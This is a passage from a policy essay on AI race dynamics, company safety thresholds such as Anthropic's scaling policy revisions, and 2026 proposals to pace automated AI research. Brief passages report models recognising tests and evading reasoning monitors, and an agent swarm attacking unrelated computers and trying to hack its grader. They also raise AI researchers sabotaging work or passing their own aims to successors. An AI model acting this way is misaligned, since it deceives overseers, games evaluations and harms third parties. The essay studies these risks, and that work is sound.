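A failed breakout could also harm a state much more than the example assumes. Israel and the United States bombed Iran when it came close to having a nuclear weapon, and a state caught building superintelligence might expect the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. Suppose failure lowers a state's payoff by 20 and the risk of losing control is 10 per cent. Far from the edge, where nine attempts in ten fail, the value of breaking the deal drops from 6 to −12. Near the edge it drops only from 36 to 28, and the deal still fails. Threats of punishment therefore work best when the parties stop early.

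States may also start from unequal positions, which made coordination harder in laboratory experiments. If the leader has a 60 per cent chance of breaking out from just below the edge and the follower has a 20 per cent chance, then at a 10 per cent risk of losing control, the leader gains 36 by breaking the deal and the follower gains 12. When keeping the deal is worth 15, only the leader breaks it. In the Subversion world of Roussel and colleagues, the follower defects instead, but there the leader could pause and still expect to win. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could offer concessions to make the deal worth more to the leader. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth more than 21, which exceeds the 15 that each state gets from keeping the deal.

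Leaders may also disagree about *q*. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 30 per cent expects a loss of 12 from a breakout near the edge, while one that puts it at 10 per cent expects a gain of 36. One optimistic government is enough to break the deal, so a more cautious government has reason to fear a breakout that it would never attempt itself. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore help a deal as much as a well-chosen line.

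### Playing more than once

States would also face the decision repeatedly, perhaps every few months for years. Repetition often helps people cooperate, because each can threaten to punish the other later. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that it may help less here, because there may be no later round in which to punish a state that has built AGI.

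Their model has two countries that develop AI either at a normal pace or faster and with less care. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries, both pay a shared cost *c* when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries still has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. In a single round, the net gain from hurrying while the rival does not is

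*G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If *G* is positive the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is negative mutual restraint is stable. Now suppose AGI arrives in any given round with chance *r*, and that until then restraint earns a country *g* more per round than hurrying would. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, restraint is stable when

*G* × *r*/(1 − *r*) < *g*

*G* is multiplied by about 0.11 when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next round, and by 1 when the chance is 50 per cent. If the prize outweighs the risk, the temptation is nine times as strong at 50 per cent as at 10 per cent. If the risk outweighs the prize, the higher chance strengthens the case for restraint. The example with the stopping line shows the same pattern, although Abraham and colleagues built their model to study the pace of development.

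Repeated games also let the countries react to each other. Each might promise to hold back until the other races, and then to race forever. That threat works well if many rounds probably remain and each country gains more from mutual restraint than from a race. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because the violator may have won before the punishment begins. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each made rivalry between the United States and China worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after the model included existential and other large-scale risks that accumulate.

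## Company safety thresholds: what happened as models came near them

The game models assume that a state knows how close it is to the line. AI companies have had to find this out in practice. Since 2023, several have named capabilities they consider dangerous and promised to act when their systems reach them, and some systems have since come close. The comparison with states is loose, because the companies had no binding agreement with one another and each mostly judged its own systems. Their experience is still the nearest thing to direct evidence of what happens to a capability line when developers approach it.

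### If a model can, the company must

The promises are if-then commitments. If a model shows capability X, the company must delay it until safeguard Y is in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get that help. The company does not have to slow down for dangers that have not appeared yet. It also decides on its response early, as Gandhi does in Alexander's story when he swears an oath before taking the first pill.

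Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central pledge, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety measures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

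In the same month, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that a pause at one company should spread to the others. A developer whose model failed a set of danger tests would stop work on it and notify its rivals, which would stop work on similar models until researchers had studied the capability and put precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett did not set the danger threshold, which they called one of the hardest parts of the scheme to define. They also warned that companies that agreed to pause together might break antitrust law.

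Karnofsky suggested six thresholds, which he called tripwires, including help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. He wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For biology, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. The tests that companies used in 2024 were much easier. An easy test is informative only while models fail it. A model that cannot answer questions about viruses cannot guide anyone to a weapon, but passing such a test does not show whether a model is dangerous.

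### Biological weapons

The early biology thresholds were matters of degree. The threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy was whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Google DeepMind's was whether a model could "significantly" enable a non-expert, and OpenAI's was whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Karnofsky pointed out that such words leave a lot of room for interpretation.

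According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had crossed its lower threshold for biological and other such weapons. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It did not need to show that the model had actually crossed the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Caution was practical in this case because Anthropic could add the safeguards by itself at a reasonable cost.

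By 2026 Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached the lower threshold, now called CB-1, which covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and the weapons had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19.

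Anthropic changed this definition on 26 May. To meet the definition in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able to replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whose expertise is the main barrier to new weapons. The new definition is easier to meet in one respect, because a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 is now enough. But it requires more of the model, since replacing a world-class specialist is harder than significantly helping a team.

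In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the new CB-2 threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the February definition. Mythos 5 may therefore have been above the February threshold, but outsiders cannot be sure, because that threshold also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of that decision, noted how heavily the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human labour.

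Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests. Thirty-two participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Twenty-seven said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

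But no team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited superficially relevant research and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. A model with those weaknesses cannot replace a leading specialist, so Anthropic put it below CB-2.

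Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. That complaint is hard to answer, because one measure had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5 while another was still very low, and a reader could not tell how far either would have had to rise for the model to cross the threshold. He also doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

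This matters less at Anthropic because the company has acted before a model clearly crosses a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds when it released Mythos 5, and proposes formal warning levels between them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public gets a version called Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A promised halt to development is harder to phase in than safeguards like these.

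### Automated AI research

The other threshold concerns AI systems that develop better AI systems. Some people now want states to set their threshold at this point too. Anthropic cares about it because faster AI research could bring on every other danger sooner, and has reworded the threshold repeatedly.

| Date | What would cross Anthropic's line |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model can copy itself and adapt without human help |
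| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, or can dramatically speed up AI progress |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As before, but Anthropic specifies that overall AI capability must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
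| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

The first change was in which abilities the thresholds covered. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of self-copying ability it had first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards. It kept this ability as a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and added the ability to do AI research as a threshold.

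Under the July 2026 wording, "double" means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows ninefold in a normal year, and would grow 81-fold in a year of progress at double the rate. The company compares the current rate with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

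Earlier versions had left unclear whether AI would cross the threshold by only keeping progress at its usual rate, and the July revision said it would not. For example, progress might fall to half its usual rate as other sources of improvement ran out, if AI systems doing research didn't make up the difference. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because the overall rate had not risen. This is a reasonable choice for a company worried about runaway acceleration, but the wrong one for anyone who wants to know how much of the research AI is doing.

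OpenAI and Google DeepMind also moved towards measuring pace. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated AI research as part of a category called model autonomy. In April 2025 the company gave self-improvement its own category. A model would reach the top level if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 level for several months. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, the test was whether a model could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory. The February 2025 version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The companies that measured speed therefore used different multiples and baselines.

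On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. As with biology, though, it found this increasingly difficult to rule out, and it said the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, was less sure. It had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which a developer can cross while still some way from the point of danger.

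Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. This best estimate fell almost exactly on Anthropic's threshold, but the plausible range ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the true figure could have been on either side. Similarly, a nuclear test with a measured yield of 150 kilotons could be lawful or unlawful.

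Within days, opinions diverged on whether Anthropic had met the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged that the threshold had not been met. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology decision, rejected this judgment.

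### Dropping the promise to pause

By then the threshold no longer had its original consequence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first versions of the policy required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this requirement with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally.

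Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous tests made it hard to argue publicly that other companies and governments should act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

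The new policy's main argument, however, is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

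But a commitment is meant to bind a company even when it later wants to act differently. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every AI company's safety promises worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic retained some promises to delay models under certain conditions. If a model crosses the AI research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. These promises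 depend on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, so the November dispute could affect whether they applied.

### Why it is hard to tell how near a model is

Anthropic's first policy required a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, even if the next model used six times as much effective computing power. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure. It admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the buffer and that the science was too immature to predict how large a buffer it needed. It also allowed up to six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, because testing every three months had left teams little time to improve their methods.

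*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work, is doubling about every 3.6 months, so it roughly triples in six. It also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A laboratory trial that lasts half a year may therefore describe its model accurately but reveal little about how close the newest model is to the threshold.

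The 2024 policy also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, instead of running a fixed set of tests. This is sensible, because fixed tests can miss new risks. But a developer that has to rule out a danger will eventually fail to do so, often well before anyone can show that the danger exists. Between those two points, its decision depends on how burdensome the precautions are. At the lower biology threshold, Anthropic acted as though the model had crossed, which required some filters and better security. Treating a model as over the AI research threshold would require much more, and Anthropic concluded that its model had not crossed it. Two cases do not prove a pattern, and the evidence in them differed, but a state whose only permitted response is to stop would have the same incentive to conclude that a threshold had not been crossed.

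Tests also become less reliable if a model can recognise them, because it may then behave differently. A model trained to avoid dangerous behaviour, or one with aims of its own, might hide an ability during a test and use it later. Nuclear inspectors had to deal with governments that might hide uranium, but not with uranium that changed its behaviour when measured. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its analysis the possibility that Anthropic's models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

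### Competition or better knowledge

Companies may have revised their thresholds because of competitive pressure or because they learned where the thresholds should have been. If learning explains the revisions, some should have made the policies stricter, and some did. Anthropic added the AI research threshold in 2024 and a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, and in 2026 it began to require outside review in some cases. The April 2026 clarification also fixed an ambiguity, because researchers can become twice as productive without doubling the pace of AI progress.

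The timing of the changes looks worse. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stronger security, it excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that security had to stop. It redefined CB-2 shortly before it judged Mythos 5, and redefined the AI research line a week before the date on which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed it. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change. On insiders, for example, it argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees able to steal one added little. Companies also discover flaws in their wording when they have to apply it, so honest corrections would cluster around difficult decisions too. The dates alone can't show whether Anthropic was correcting its rules or loosening them to avoid their consequences.

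The reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it passed a threshold without adequate safeguards is clearer. Better knowledge can explain why the company thought its thresholds were vaguer than it had hoped, but not why it would no longer promise to stop. Its own explanation was largely that rivals would carry on and that governments had not acted. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while still competing. The promise it dropped had never forced it to stop, but might have made it fall behind its rivals if it had.

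### What carries over to states

The promise that failed in February 2026 committed one company to hold back alone. We can infer little from this about whether a mutual promise would have failed, because nobody had made one. Anthropic's remaining commitments resemble the strategy of a player in a Stag Hunt, who holds back if the others do. But the company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions for holding back are met. Governments could send inspectors to find out, and antitrust law would not stop governments from making a deal with one another.

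A treaty would also be harder to reword than a company policy. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and didn't need a rival's consent for any of them. The United States and China would both have to agree to any change in a treaty, which would make a threshold harder to weaken gradually but also harder to correct. If they had signed a treaty in February 2026 using Anthropic's phrase about fitting two years of progress into one, they would have found within weeks that the phrase had two meanings, and each country could have insisted on the one that suited it.

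Governments would have almost the same difficulty measuring how close a model is to a threshold, although their errors may run the other way. A company judging its own model has reason to decide that a doubtful case is below the threshold, while a government suspicious of its rival has reason to decide that it is above, as American officials did with Soviet nuclear tests. More access would help, but METR had far more than a rival government is likely to get and still found that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

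Sharing that evidence would itself be a problem, because a state trying to prove that it was still below the threshold might have to reveal information that would help its rival reach it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

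## Automated AI research as the line: the proposals of 2026

Many people now want governments to adopt automated AI research as a threshold, though Anthropic and METR found that threshold very hard to judge. Automated research becomes recursive self-improvement when each system helps build a better one, which speeds up the next round of research. The rounds may get shorter and shorter, but the people who test the systems and write the safeguards do not speed up to match.

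A system that does excellent AI research might still be unable to seize power or design a pathogen, so this line differs from the point where AI becomes dangerous. The argument for stopping at the line is that developers will probably cross it first, and may then reach the dangerous point before anyone can measure how close they are. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an AI system doing the research could eventually sabotage it, or train its successor to share its aims instead of its developers'.

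### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this will accelerate progress. They said competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

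The signers asked for the ability to slow or stop AI development, but they named no capability at which pacing should begin, no permitted speed and no date. They also did not say how China would take part. These omissions probably explain some of the support, since people can agree that the world should be able to stop even if they would never agree on a stopping line.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, echoed Schelling's ideas when he said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Researchers might already have suspected that colleagues at other companies were worried too, but now they can all read the same list of names. They can infer from it that their rivals might be willing to stop somewhere, but not at what point.

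### Twelve September

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

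Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He was explicit that pacing does not mean halting model training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

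*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. These endorsements were weak commitments. Anthropic promised to take the first step, the use of outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators can check whether a laboratory is keeping a promise to slow down, but they do not slow development themselves, and nobody had yet promised a slowdown of a specific size.

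In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A leading company may be sincere in proposing that everyone slow down and still benefit from keeping its rivals behind.

The Chinese government had the same suspicion about the United States. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that such talk would only disrupt global AI governance. President Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". He came close to describing a winner-take-all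 race, the case in which a pause is hardest to sustain in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

### One dialogue with two names

Even so, the two governments made a small agreement within two weeks. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side may build.

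The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which China's State Council called a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it with "super intelligence", so the American text is about AI in general. The ambiguity is harmless in an announcement of talks, but in a treaty banning superintelligence it would leave the parties unsure whether they had banned a hypothetical system or the ones they already use.

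Shortly before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two sides would also exchange standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That would be a modest first step towards a shared line, because two states that test models differently cannot agree on which ones have crossed it. At the meeting on 19 November, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

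Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Always" allows no exceptions, which is the kind of limit Schelling would have wanted. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is still involved in the decision, and a foreign government cannot watch him do it.

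### Banning traits, banning the loop

American politicians and researchers have proposed more definite rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

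A law that forbade only superintelligence would take effect too late to enforce, so legislators need to ban a precursor. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, states the objection in its title. Anything that reliably appears before superintelligence may already exist in a weaker form. A hypothetical ban on any system that can improve another AI system's software, for example, would cover ordinary programming assistants. People who want to pause AI development now may not mind a wide ban, but they would still have to persuade a legislature to outlaw products that more than a billion people use.

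In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not affect a hospital that uses AI to read scans. It would target the activity that worries the companies' own employees, rather than every system with a suspicious ability. But "AI that builds better AI" already describes much of what happens at the leading companies, so legislators would have to specify how much of the building AI may do, or ban practices that the industry has relied on for some time.

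### Limiting the tools and the chips

The AI Futures Project, a research group, tried to avoid this difficulty with rules about which models a company uses and what it does with its chips. Lifland and colleagues wrote their proposals in about a week after the employees' statement, as domestic counterparts to Plan A, the group's international scheme. They call the proposals tentative and set out four options.

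The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the best models, including those that companies keep for themselves. The government could require a company to use all its computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap until the government is ready for something more refined.

Under the second option, a company would use at least 70 per cent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training more capable models. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors would not need to make the difficult distinction between safety research and research that makes models more capable. A company that used the safety share to find a better training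 method would therefore be giving that method to its competitors. It would also be giving it to China, a drawback that Lifland and colleagues do not weigh in their summary.

The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Lifland and colleagues recommend either this or the division of computing power, but not both. The last option, which they think would be the best if governments could manage it, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would check that a company imposed, say, less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each month. A company that stayed just under that cap for a year would impose a risk of about 11 per cent. The assessments would also be subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse or bungle them.

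Amodei has since adopted a milder version of the third option. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" but describes a pause as both infeasible and undesirable. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. It also reports that Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety and security work, and describes the step as an experiment and not a permanent commitment.

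A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the length of the wait matters. Suppose that each generation of models needs help from the one before, and that a company takes 13 weeks to develop a generation today but automation later cuts this to one week. The table shows how many generations the company could complete in a year.

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | 13 weeks to develop a generation | 1 week to develop a generation |
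|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 52 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 17 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Nine months | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A fixed wait slows fast research a lot and slow research only a little, as a guard against runaway improvement should. With a 14-day wait, however, the company could still complete 17 generations in a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would hold it to roughly today's pace, and only the nine-month wait would make it much slower than that. The real effect would be smaller in every case, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

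These waiting periods would slow AI development but not stop it. As soon as a better model is old enough, it replaces the best one now allowed to do research. Two states that followed the rule perfectly would keep moving towards dangerous capabilities, and would need a separate rule for when to stop.

### Does automation begin anywhere?

Schelling's limits worked because they differed in kind from the alternatives. Parekh divides the automation of AI research into three stages, which help show where such a difference might lie. In the first, people design the experiments, write the code and judge the results, with help from AI. In the second, AI does most of this work while people supervise. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no person involved. Parekh thinks the industry is in the second stage.

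One of the two clear lines in this process is "no AI in AI research". It is as simple as "no gas", but developers crossed it years ago. Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models now wrote most of the leading companies' code, though they could hardly program four years earlier. A government could order developers back behind the line, but it would have to forbid tools that every programmer now uses.

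The other clear line is "no AI research without people". No one has crossed it yet, and Amodei's phrase about preventing "full" recursive self-improvement seems to refer to it. The rule is easy to state, but a company could comply on paper by keeping one employee who approved each experiment without understanding it. The line may also come too late, since research could become dangerously fast while a few hundred people still supervised it.

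The danger probably grows somewhere between those lines, where AI's role is a matter of degree. It might write 80 per cent of the code or 95, and propose a third of the experiments or most of them. Even if AI writes most of the code, somebody still has to decide what is worth trying, and that may be the slowest part of research. The share of code written by AI could therefore approach 100 per cent with little effect on the pace of research, which could then jump when AI became good at choosing experiments. That jump would be a real threshold rather than a gradual change, but outsiders could not see it in the share of code, the statistic that companies most often quote.

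### What anyone can measure

If the line must be a matter of degree, the parties need a good measure. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, which is doubling about every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues report that it was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

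The rise has been fast, but nothing distinguishes 27 hours from 20 or 40. A treaty could set the line at 40 hours because that is a working week, which has some of the appeal of a round number. At the present pace, though, models would go from 27 hours to 40 in about two months, and the parties could spend that long arguing about one test. The measure also depends on which tasks the testers choose, and it covers programming much better than work that is hard to score, such as deciding which research question matters.

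The time horizon helps show what an age limit would do. At the current rate it doubles two and a half times in nine months, so a model old enough to be used for AI research could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest model could. Over 14 days, the difference would be about 9 per cent. If the rule succeeded in slowing progress, these differences would shrink.

A simpler idea is to count the computing power used to train each model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and another signer of the July statement, gives reasons to doubt this approach in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 FLOP in training, so a rule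 that forbade larger training runs would have allowed them. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

This testimony comes from a company with an interest in how governments regulate it, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor AI research from outside by counting the chips used in training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That favours the division Lifland and colleagues propose, because their rule would restrict all the chips a company uses for experiments, including those that never contribute to a large training run.

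They would use capability measurements mainly to adjust such rules. A government would combine many tests into one score, keep some of the tests private so companies could not train for them, and raise the compulsory shares if the score rose too quickly. An error in the score would make a rule somewhat too strict or too loose. If the score were the stopping line, the same error could lead to an accusation of cheating, as happened with Soviet nuclear tests measured at slightly more than 150 kilotons.

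### A line that people draw

Someone who favours this line can grant that automation comes by degrees but argue that a rule can create a clear line even where no natural one exists. The Iran deal's limit of 5,060 centrifuges was arbitrary, but inspectors could check compliance by counting.

The reply is right about clarity, as the age limit shows. There is usually a good answer to when a model finished training, but not to how much of the research AI is doing. Inspectors with access to a company's records could check the training date and see which models its researchers were using.

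Inspectors would still face disputes. A company might take a nine-month-old model, retrain it slightly with last month's methods and call it old. Companies update their models constantly, so the rule would need to say how much retraining makes a model new. If safety work were exempt, as it is under Anthropic's own wait, inspectors would also have to decide what counts as safety work. A better method of making models follow instructions, for example, can advance both safety and capabilities. Publishing the results would discourage companies from abusing the exemption, but a state might not mind publishing a discovery late if it had already used it.

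A written rule doesn't by itself give the parties a reason to keep to it. Nine months is one of many possible waits, and Lifland and colleagues offer it only as a best guess. A state that wanted eight could say that nobody had shown nine was safer. Unlike the ban on using nuclear weapons, a new rule would have no history of being followed, so at first it would have to depend on inspections and penalties. Negotiators could help by tying the wait to an event, such as the end of an outside audit, instead of a number of days. Using a model before its audit would then be different in kind from waiting a little less.

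### Permanent second place

Any of these rules would affect the leader and the follower differently. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

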